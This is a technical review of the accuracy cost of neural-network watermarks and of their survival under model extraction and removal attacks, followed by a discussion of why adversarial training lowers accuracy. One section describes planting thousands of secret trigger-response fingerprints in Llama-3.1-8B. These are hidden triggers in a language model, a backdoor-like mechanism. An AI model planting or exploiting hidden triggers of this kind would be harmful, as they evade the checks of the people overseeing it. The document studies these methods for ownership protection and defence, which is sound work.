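Hu and colleagues also tested how well each watermark survives copying. The thief had a fifth of the original training images and trained a copy on the watermarked model's outputs. Hu and colleagues set the detection threshold to wrongly flag at most one of 20 unwatermarked models. On CIFAR-10, they detected 20% of the copies when the triggers were unrelated images, 80% with the entangled watermark and 100% with MEA-Defender. These watermarks reduced accuracy by 0.5, 3.1 and 17.7 points, respectively.

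In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Imagenette, the watermarks that survived extraction better also reduced accuracy more. The surrogate model matched 5.8% of the triggers for randomized smoothing, 15.8% for the entangled watermark, 33.2% for the margin-based watermark and 49.3% for MEA-Defender. Accuracy losses rose in the same order, from 1.1 points for randomized smoothing to 10.4 points for MEA-Defender. In Ngo and colleagues' ResNet experiments, the entangled watermark reduced accuracy the most, and its surrogates matched 69% of the house-number triggers, compared with 18% for the plain trigger set.

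However, triggers taken from the task data don't necessarily reduce accuracy much. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon (2022) gave random labels to between 40 and 128 training images. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.66 points on CIFAR-10, and 0.9 points when they adapted a network already trained on ImageNet. A network can memorise such images one at a time, as it can with Kim and colleagues' ordinary triggers.

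The accuracy loss seems to be larger when the triggers teach the network a more general rule. Hu and colleagues tested this by rotating 250 images from one CIFAR-10 class and labelling them in two ways. When every trigger had the same wrong label, test accuracy fell from 93.83% to 82.52%. When each had a random label, accuracy was 91.55%. The class makes up only a tenth of the test set, so the 11.3-point drop with the shared label must include errors on other classes.

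The shared label also survived copying better. The copy gave the owner's label on 46.53% of the triggers with the shared label and 13.07% with random labels, while an unwatermarked model did so on 9.20%. This makes sense because a network can learn one rule for 250 images that share a wrong label, and its answers to other images can reveal that rule to a thief. Random labels follow no rule, so the network has to memorise them. But further training on ordinary images removed most of the watermark in both cases, leaving the owner's label on 10.13% of the triggers with the shared label and 16.13% with random labels.

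Hu and colleagues argue that some conflict is unavoidable if the owner can see only the suspect model's top class. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the true class, $Y_w$ the owner's label, and $C$ the number of classes. If the owner's labels are independent of the true classes, then

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

The left side is the information the answer gives about the owner's label to someone who already knows the true class. With ten classes, an answer can carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If all that capacity is used to identify the true class, none is left for the watermark.

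The inequality is correct, but it compares the two kinds of information on the same inputs. A model could give the owner's label on all 100 triggers and still classify every test image correctly, because the test set contains no triggers. The bound alone therefore does not show that test accuracy has to fall. For that, learning the triggers would also have to change the model's answers to other images.

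A large loss of accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive. On Caltech-101, an image dataset with about a hundred kinds of object, the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, and Hu and colleagues caught only 35% of the copies. Randomized smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the same dataset, and they caught all the copies. MEA-Defender lowered accuracy by 15.7 points on CIFAR-100, but they caught none of its copies. The margin-based watermark did little better in Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where the surrogate matched 9% of the triggers.

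Some watermarks survive copying and lower accuracy only a little. Hu and colleagues detected every copy of a model with Xiao and colleagues' class-feature watermark, on all three image datasets. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on Caltech-101. Ngo and colleagues got a similar result on a ViT with adversarial parametric perturbation, which looks for small changes to the weights that would erase the watermark and trains the network to withstand them. The copy matched 96.5% of the house-number triggers, and the watermarked source model was slightly more accurate than the unwatermarked one. These triggers all had the label "airplane", so an unrelated model might match more than a tenth of them by chance. But a copy of the ViT watermarked with a plain trigger set matched only 27.5%, so chance probably explains little of the result.

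The link between a watermark's accuracy loss and its survival is weaker still when the thief has the weights and modifies the model directly. Qiu and colleagues tested an attack, Neural Dehydration, that reconstructs substitutes for the secret triggers from inside the network and then trains the network to forget them. The margin-based watermark kept 23% of its triggers. Exponential weighting kept 89% and the pixel-signature scheme 93%, although these two each lowered accuracy by less than half a point on the same dataset. Making triggers harder to reconstruct evidently does not require as much accuracy loss as making them survive copying.

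### Why the reported costs differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference model. Despite its name, Li and colleagues' "Base" model is watermarked with an ordinary trigger set. Zhu and colleagues report an unwatermarked model for Imagenette but not in their CIFAR comparison. Their most accurate CIFAR-10 model, whose triggers have correct labels, scored 94.04%. The margin-based model scored 8.3 points lower, which is at least consistent with the 8.5-point drop on Imagenette.

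Taking the unwatermarked baseline from another study would be worse, because training conditions alone can change accuracy by more than most watermarks do. Hu and colleagues' unwatermarked ResNet-18 scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10, while Ngo and colleagues' scored 87.86%. Ngo and colleagues trained theirs for only 50 passes on about 70% of the training images, because they kept the rest for later experiments. Li and colleagues used half of the images and trained for 200 passes. Subtracting one study's watermarked accuracy from another's unwatermarked accuracy could easily make a harmless watermark appear to reduce accuracy by several points.

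Chance also affects measured accuracy, which matters most for methods that reduce accuracy only slightly. For a model with 94% accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.24 points, and accuracy also varies between training runs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.0 points for most source models. A drop of 0.3 points in a single run is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

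Ngo and colleagues' ViT results probably show this problem. All eight models watermarked with versions of the plain trigger set were more accurate than the unwatermarked model, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. It would be surprising if 200 mislabelled images helped that much. The unwatermarked run may have been unlucky, or the extra trigger batches may have helped a network that had not finished learning. Ngo and colleagues report no repeated runs that could settle the question.

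Qiu and colleagues' results may also contain a clerical error. The models watermarked with noise triggers and with unrelated-image triggers have identical accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (92.42%) and CIFAR-100 (73.85%). One such match between separately trained models could be a coincidence, but two matches to the second decimal place suggest that somebody copied a row. I would not put much weight on either pair.

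The watermark's own settings are harder to check. The entangled watermark lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.1 points in Qiu and colleagues' study, 3.1 in Hu and colleagues' and almost 6 in the other two. Qiu and colleagues' model matched all its triggers, but they did not test extraction, so their version may have lost little accuracy because it entangled the triggers only weakly. Kim and colleagues' version lost 5.9 points and matched only 27% of its triggers, so their rerun is poor evidence of how much accuracy the method loses when it works.

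### Five figures for one watermark

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies especially widely for randomized smoothing. Kim and colleagues report 84.17%, Li and colleagues 91.10%, Hu and colleagues 92.4%, and Zhu and colleagues 93.95%. Ngo and colleagues' eight ResNet versions scored between 86.49% and 88.16%.

The lowest figure is more likely due to details of the watermarking procedure than to the amount of training data. Li and colleagues trained a smaller network on half of CIFAR-10, and it was about seven points more accurate than the one Kim and colleagues trained on most of the dataset for the same number of passes. Bansal and colleagues noticed that their method lowered test accuracy, and recovered some of the loss by training normally for the first five passes before adding the watermark. They also averaged each trigger update over 100 random draws of noise, while Ngo and colleagues used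 50. A rerun that handles these details differently could produce a noticeably different model.

Hu and colleagues' comparison is the soundest of the five because they trained 20 models with the watermark and 20 without it, all on the same network. The watermark lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Ngo and colleagues also compared their watermarked models with a proper unwatermarked one, but they didn't repeat the runs. Their results range from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.4. The choice of trigger labels seems to affect accuracy here. The four versions with a single label for all triggers averaged 86.9%, about one point below the unwatermarked model, while the four with varied labels averaged 88.1%, slightly above it.

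Kim and colleagues' reference model is also reasonable, and their three runs agree fairly well, but their cost of 7.9 points is so far from the other results that it probably reflects their implementation. The remaining two figures cannot give a cost, but both suggest that it was small. Li and colleagues' model was 0.7 points more accurate than their model with an ordinary trigger set, and Zhu and colleagues' model was within 0.1 points of their best watermarked model. Li and colleagues' ViT with randomized smoothing, at 17.61%, evidently failed to train.

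Randomized smoothing therefore seems most likely to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one or two percentage points. The drop may be larger on harder tasks, since Hu and colleagues measured 3.4 points on CIFAR-100.

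## How does the cost change as the watermark is made stronger?

Most of the accuracy losses described so far come from one version of each watermark, with settings that its designers or testers chose. An owner can raise those settings, for example by widening the margin or adding more noise during training. When researchers have tried this, copies have usually kept more of the watermark and the source model has usually become less accurate. However, some settings lower accuracy without helping copies keep much more of the watermark.

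### Margin, number of triggers and loss weight

Kim and colleagues varied three settings of their margin-based watermark, one at a time, on CIFAR-10. They published the results only as graphs, so the direction and rough shape of each curve are clear but the exact values are not.

The first experiment used one to eight PGD steps, with a bound of 1/255 per step. Wider margins lowered the source model's accuracy and raised the share of triggers that the surrogate matched. Going by the main results for ordinary triggers and for five steps, each extra 1/255 of margin lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average and let the surrogate match about 16 more of the 100 triggers.

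That rate of saving cannot continue for long, and even with eight steps the surrogate missed some triggers. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to give every trigger a wide enough margin in the source model. If so, widening the margin further mainly disturbs the weights and does little to protect those triggers.

The source model stayed accurate with 25 to 100 triggers but became less accurate with more than 100. This is probably because each added trigger is another place where the network has to give a wrong label with a margin around it. Extra weight in the loss can't explain the drop, because the objective averages over the triggers, so their total weight doesn't depend on how many there are.

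An owner may not need even 100 triggers. If the trigger labels are chosen at random from ten classes, an unrelated model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching at least 9 of 25 labels. The surrogates in the main experiment matched about half or more of their triggers, so 25 triggers would probably have been enough to identify them.

The third setting was the loss weight $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.25 to 4. With 100 triggers, each one counts as much as about 125 ordinary images at the lowest weight and about 2,000 at the highest. Low weights left the source model more accurate, but the surrogate lost more triggers. On average, high weights reduced the source model's accuracy and helped more triggers survive in the surrogate, but the share that survived varied a lot between runs, as it also did with the widest margins. An owner who sets the weight or the margin too high can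 therefore lose accuracy and still end up with a weak watermark in the surrogate.

The source model matched every trigger throughout these experiments, so its own watermark accuracy does not show whether the settings are strong enough. To find out, the owner has to extract a few surrogates and test them.

A larger region around each trigger also doesn't help against every attack. Qiu and colleagues made the region smaller to stop thieves who have the weights and try to reconstruct the triggers. Their triggers carry a small random patch, and they trained the network to give the true label when noise is added to the patch. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of triggers that survived such an attack from 3% to 99% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.24 points, to 92.79%. They did not test extraction, where a smaller region may well be a disadvantage.

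### More noise in the weights

The randomized-smoothing watermark of Bansal and colleagues puts the margin around the network's weights instead of around the trigger images. In each pass through the data, the network first trains normally on ordinary images. The training program then adds random noise to all the weights and calculates the update that would move the noisy network toward giving the owner's labels on the triggers. It averages this update over many random draws of noise and applies the average to the original weights. The noise increases in 20 steps to a maximum standard deviation $\sigma$, because adding a large amount at once makes training unstable.

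The resulting guarantee, or certificate, applies to the median watermark accuracy over many noisy copies of the suspect model, so the owner needs that model's weights. Let $h_p(\theta)$ be the $p$-th quantile of watermark accuracy among noisy copies of a model with weights $\theta$, so that $h_{50\%}$ is the median. If a thief changes the weights by $\delta$, then

$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \ge h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta) \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon$$

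where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 1. $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16, so the guarantee is the accuracy that about 84% of the noisy copies reach. The thief's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by up to one standard deviation. In the worst case, results that used to make up the bottom 16% now make up the bottom half, so the old 16th percentile becomes the new median. With more noise the cloud is wider, and a change of the same size matters less. For $\sigma = 1.2$, the guarantee at distance 1 is about the 20th percentile.

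Bansal and colleagues estimated these percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies. For comparison, they also searched for the most damaging weight change of length 1 and found one that lowered a model's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.1%. The table gives their results for three noise levels. The accuracy cost is in percentage points, and the other results are in per cent. The unwatermarked model scored 89.3%.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Test accuracy | Accuracy cost | Guaranteed watermark accuracy at distance 1.0 | At distance 1.2 | At distance 1.4 |
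|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00 | 3.3 | 51 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 84.56 | 4.7 | 63 | 13 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 84.18 | 5.1 | 98 | 74 | 24 |

The first increase in noise raised the guarantee at distance 1 by 12 points and lowered test accuracy by 1.4 points. The second raised the guarantee by 35 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But 0.4 points is about the standard error of a test with 10,000 images, and the table reports no repeated runs. The total fall of 1.8 points is probably real, but accuracy could follow almost any curve between the lowest and highest noise levels.

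With the same training settings, the network failed to learn at $\sigma = 1.5$. Bansal and colleagues found other settings that worked at this level and gave a stronger watermark, but left the results out because they weren't comparable.

A better certificate may not mean that the watermark survives copying better. Bansal and colleagues measured survival after copying only at $\sigma = 1$. Their thief started from the owner's weights, which should preserve more of the watermark than starting from random ones. On CIFAR-10, after 50 passes of training on the source model's top-class answers, the stolen model matched 81% of the triggers, compared with 30% when the owner had not used noise. When the thief trained on true labels instead, the noise did not help, and the stolen model matched 9% to 11% of the triggers, compared with 14% to 17% without noise. The median match rate over noisy copies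 of the stolen model remained at 100% in all these cases, but an owner can't compute it without the thief's weights.

How well a watermark survives extraction also depends on the kind of trigger. The noise sweep appears to have used photographs with text stamped on them, since its figures for $\sigma = 1$ match those for such triggers. When Ngo and colleagues extracted surrogates from models with this type of watermark, 4.5% of stamped triggers survived on a ResNet and 3% on a ViT, compared with 30.5% and 87.5% of triggers that were unrelated photographs. Choosing different triggers may therefore protect the watermark against extraction better than adding noise.

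### Does a harder task make the watermark cost more?

Bansal and colleagues found that watermarking at the same noise level lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. They point out that the drop does not consistently grow with the difficulty of the task, since CIFAR-100 is much harder than CIFAR-10.

However, the same noise produced watermarks of different strengths on different datasets. With stamped triggers, the guaranteed watermark accuracy at distance 0.8 was 93% on CIFAR-10 and only 3% on MNIST. Further training at the higher of two learning rates completely removed the CIFAR-100 watermark, even as measured by the noisy-copy test, while the CIFAR-10 watermark scored 100% on that test. The CIFAR-100 model may have lost less accuracy partly because its watermark was weaker.

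Other experiments suggest that watermarking reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Hu and colleagues found a larger accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for the same method. Jia and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes in a task and found that their watermarked models became significantly less accurate than unwatermarked ones. Difficulty probably does matter, but its effect is hard to measure unless the watermarks are equally strong.

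### Mixing triggers with ordinary images

The entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues has a setting that controls how similarly the network represents triggers and ordinary images. To make the triggers, the owner takes images from one class, stamps a small square on them, and labels them as a second class, the target. For harder tasks, the images come from a different dataset. A network trained normally on these triggers tends to process them with separate neurons from those it uses for ordinary images.

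To prevent this separation, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. It compares two groups, the triggers and the ordinary images of the target class, by their positions in a hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|z_i - z_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|z_i - z_k\|^2/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of image $i$, $g_i$ is its group, and $T$ sets how quickly the influence of other images fades with distance. The fraction measures how much of an image's neighbourhood belongs to its own group. When the groups are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The fraction falls and the loss rises as the groups overlap more. The owner wants overlap, so training minimises the cross-entropy minus $\kappa$ times the sum of this loss over the layers. A larger $\kappa$ mixes the groups more strongly.

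In a graph of the effect of $\kappa$, a value of around 10 gave about the same test accuracy as an unwatermarked model. The watermark success rate, excluding matches that an unwatermarked model would also produce, was about 40%. At larger values, the success rate approached 100%, but test accuracy dropped significantly.

The share of trigger batches in training had a similar effect, and its usable range was narrow. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, extraction could remove the watermark if the network trained on more than three times as much ordinary data as trigger data. If the network trained on less ordinary data than trigger data, test accuracy dropped sharply.

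Jia and colleagues also trained many models with different combinations of settings. On Fashion MNIST, as accuracy neared its maximum, each further gain weakened the watermark more. On Speech Commands, a set of recordings of single words, many combinations left almost no watermark, but a few gave both high accuracy and a strong watermark. A bad combination can therefore result in both lower accuracy and a weaker watermark, and varying only one setting may make the trade-off look steeper than it has to be.

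The choice of network also had a large effect. On Fashion MNIST, the entangled watermark lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.2 points compared with a plain trigger set, and 58% of its triggers survived extraction. On a ResNet, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and only 25% survived. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output. Jia and colleagues think this makes it harder to blend triggers with images that share almost no features with them. If the owner forces them together anyway, the network may confuse ordinary images of the classes involved.

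A thief can also attack the watermark after extracting the model. Xiao and colleagues' attack trains the stolen model on correctly labelled images together with ordinary images that have been strongly altered and given random labels. It lowered the entangled watermark's success rate by about 91%, while accuracy fell by only about half a percent. An owner who gives up accuracy for entanglement may therefore gain little protection against a thief who uses this attack.

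### When the loss falls on one class

Zhu and colleagues relabelled photographs of one CIFAR-100 class as another and varied how often the network trained on these triggers. When it trained on them after every ordinary batch, the most frequent setting, the surrogate matched more triggers than with any of the established watermarks they tested. Training on them less often restored the source model's accuracy on the relabelled class, but the share of triggers that survived extraction fell quickly.

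In the extreme case, the surrogate matched nearly every trigger, and the source model no longer recognised the class at all, but its overall accuracy fell by only about one point. The overall drop would be larger with fewer classes. If a test set has $C$ classes of equal size and the model's accuracy on one of them falls from $a$ to zero, overall accuracy falls by $a/C$. If the model used to recognise that class perfectly, the drop is one point on CIFAR-100 and ten points on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes it would be a tenth of a point, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

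Such a model would be useless to a customer who mainly needs the lost class, however small the average loss. The sweeps of margin, noise and entanglement give only overall accuracy, so they can't rule out losses of this kind. Entanglement seems especially likely to cause them, because it involves just one or two classes of the task. On CIFAR-100, the entangled model of Jia and colleagues was 0.26 points less accurate than the one with a plain trigger set. That is 26 test images, or about a quarter of one class if all of them belong to the same class. The difference could also be chance, because accuracy varied by one to two points between runs.

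A similar problem can arise with language models when researchers average over several tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports no significant loss for three models on a range of benchmarks, except that the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse at HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper attributes this to small models being generally sensitive to further training, rather than to the watermark. That is plausible but hard to confirm without training the same model on data without the watermark for comparison.

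### Thousands of triggers in a language model

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) varied the number of triggers over a much wider range in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They called each trigger a fingerprint, which consists of a secret prompt and the response the owner trains the model to give, in this case a single token (a word or part of a word).

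When the prompts were ordinary English and the responses were random tokens, the model's average score on standard benchmarks fell significantly after 256 fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues then chose responses that were unusual but still sensible. They ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the next three. With these responses, they added 24,576 fingerprints without significantly lowering the score.

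The number of triggers therefore matters much less if each one requires only a small change in the model's behaviour. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that mislabelling ambiguous photographs reduces accuracy less than mislabelling clear ones. In an experiment with 1,024 fingerprints, Nasery and colleagues also varied how many likely tokens they skipped. The score changed little until they skipped the tokens making up 90% of the probability, then fell sharply.

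After the fingerprinted model was trained further on a public set of instructions and answers, over 60% of 8,192 sensible fingerprints survived. Adding more fingerprints lowered the share that survived, but the total number that survived still rose.

Embedding the fingerprints less firmly also preserved more of the model's general ability, but fewer fingerprints survived. Nasery and colleagues protected that ability by repeatedly pulling the model's weights back towards their original values and by mixing in text from the original model. With 1,024 sensible fingerprints, this raised the benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but lowered survival from 97.1% to 77%. With random responses, the score rose from 43.5 to 55.8 and survival fell from 39.8% to 8.9%. Sensible responses gave better results than random ones on both measures, with or without the protection.

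### Limits of the existing sweeps

The margin-based and entangled watermarks have little effect on accuracy at weak settings, but extraction removes much of them. Strong settings lower accuracy and make the benefit less dependable. Watermark survival levels off below 100% with wide margins and varies more between runs, and training with randomized smoothing can fail altogether at strong settings. None of the sweeps clearly shows accuracy levelling off, so an owner can't assume that strengthening the watermark further will leave accuracy unchanged.

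A margin of 5/255 and a noise level of 1 measure different things, so the settings cannot be compared directly. A fair comparison would adjust each watermark until the same share of triggers survived extraction, then compare the losses in accuracy. Most published comparisons use only one setting per method, so a watermark that appears to reduce accuracy more may simply have been set stronger than the others.

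The sweeps that tested extraction used small images or short recordings and networks no larger than a ResNet-34. Nasery and colleagues used a much larger model, but they tested further training instead of extraction, and today's leading models are larger still. No published sweep appears to measure both accuracy and watermark survival after extraction in a large modern model. Such a model has far more room to store exceptions, so a strong watermark might reduce its accuracy less, but it might also store them so separately that an extracted copy never learns them.

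## Why does adversarial training lower test accuracy?

Strengthening a watermark usually lowers test accuracy, and so does strengthening adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label images altered in the most harmful way allowed within a bound. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the drop from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary network scored 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% with a bound of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255, but raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 41.93%.

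Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers test accuracy. Some think the data itself makes robustness and accuracy conflict, so no classifier could be both robust and fully accurate. Others blame a shortage of training images or the training methods, in which case the drop in accuracy should shrink with more images or better methods.

### Accurate but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers owe part of their accuracy to features that are informative but easy to change. They prove that this causes a trade-off in an artificial task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

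$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first number is a strong clue that points to the right class with probability $p$. Each of the others is a weak clue, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly toward the right class.

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak number is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero in the correct direction. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

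An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the weak numbers from 0.03 to −0.03, so that their average points to the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The same change is far too small to reverse the first number, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that number is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if test accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy against changes of $2\eta$ or more is at most

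$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% test accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Out of 10,000 inputs, the first number is right for 9,500 and misleading for 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes on unaltered inputs. After the attack, an input whose first number is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose first number is misleading, so the classifier gets the attacked input right only as often as it gets the unaltered one wrong. That rate is highest, at 20%, when all 100 mistakes fall among the 500 misleading inputs. The classifier then gets 20% of the 9,500 attacked inputs right, or 1,900. It gets the other 500 wrong, because after the attack they look like inputs of the other class on which it makes no mistakes. Its accuracy under attack is therefore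 at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not remove the trade-off. It does not show whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training used only strongly related ones. They then trained ordinary classifiers on just the most informative pixels. As they added weaker pixels, test accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the artificial task.

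The size of the accuracy loss in that experiment is unclear. The paper lists 70.05% test accuracy and 74.65% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed test accuracy, and at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Adversarially trained networks also seem to use different features on photographs. The pixels that most affect their answers follow edges and outlines, while in ordinary networks the most influential pixels look like noise. This makes it plausible that ordinary networks gain accuracy from fragile features, but does not prove that a network needs them.

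Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that people are already robust and accurate, since the permitted changes are supposed to be too faint for a person to notice. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the fragile features. They also reply that even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, current networks may still depend on those features. This second reply is a large concession, because it leaves open the possibility that a better training method could remove the loss.

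### Mistakes and near misses

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the mistakes of a classifier under attack into two groups. The natural error is the share of images that it gets wrong without any alteration. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across:

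$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

This equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain why reducing one part should increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this must happen. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class switches at every step of length $\epsilon$, which is also the furthest an attacker can move an input. A classifier that always predicts the correct class has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input across a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%.

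Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \epsilon} L(f(X), f(X'))\right]$$

The first term trains the network to label unaltered images correctly. The second trains it to give an altered image the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. Raising the weight $1/\lambda$ puts more emphasis on robustness. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the bound at 0.031 (about 8/255) and PGD as the attack. All figures except the weight are percentages, and the two errors are calculated from the published accuracies.

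| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Test accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 8.69 | 64.78 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 12.09 | 46.41 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 12.99 | 42.33 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 14.78 | 37.00 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 18.28 | 31.08 | 50.64 |

As robustness rises, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of test accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered test accuracy by 4.3. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered test accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered test accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

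These figures are for one method and one network, and they are not a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues also used TRADES to train the larger network design that Mądry and colleagues had used. With a weight of 1, it reached 88.64% test accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the earlier model. Since TRADES improved both measures, the earlier model must have lost some accuracy for a reason other than its robustness. Both models' test accuracy was still well below the 95.29% of an ordinary network of the same design.

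### Too few training images

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists and every altered input has the correct label. Their simplest example uses a linear rule with three numbers per input.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is the first input number plus the third. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1). The new example moves the first weight closer to its true value, but it also changes the second weight, which was already correct.

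The result depends on which inputs occur in the test data. If the first two numbers in each input are uncorrelated and have average squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The added example was correct, but there were too few others to determine how much each of the two weights contributed to the output. With enough varied examples, the method would find the true weights and the error would fall to zero.

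If something similar happens in neural networks, the accuracy loss should shrink with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did as they added labelled CIFAR-10 images. Tsipras and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with adversarial training raising accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and lowering it when there were many.

The two results may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. One experiment could fall in the growing phase and the other in the shrinking phase. Neither can show whether the gap would disappear on photographs.

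Extra unlabelled images provide a more practical test. In robust self-training, researchers train an ordinary network on the labelled images and use it to label the others. They then train a second network on both sets, using ordinary and adversarial losses. Raghunathan and colleagues did this with 500,000 unlabelled images and a large ResNet. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with adversarial perturbations bounded by 8/255.

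| Training | Extra images | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images raised both test accuracy and robust accuracy, which suggests that improving one does not always require lowering the other. They also helped the ordinary network, so a fair comparison is between ordinary and adversarially trained networks that use the same images. On that comparison, the extra images reduced the accuracy loss from 7.9 points to 4.6, or by about two fifths.

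How the network uses the extra images also matters. A method that used them only to make the network's predictions consistent under attack had 83.2% test accuracy, lower than plain adversarial training without the images.

Training against the worst case doesn't always reduce test accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues used small rotations and shifts instead of faint pixel changes, training on the worst of ten random alterations raised test accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

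### Is the training method at fault?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) investigated whether photographs of different classes are too similar for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. They measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes were 0.220 apart. The usual attack bound is 0.031, so even if an attacker moved both images of the closest pair towards each other, they would still be 0.15 apart.

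The distances were also large enough on the other datasets they measured. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three faulty examples, and the bound was again 0.031. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird", the smallest distance was 0.180 after they removed a handful of duplicates and noisy images, and the bound was 0.005.

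Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier stays perfectly accurate even when an attacker changes each image by less than $r$. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible unaltered image. A changed image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in such data. They also reject the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues as unrealistic because its two classes overlap.

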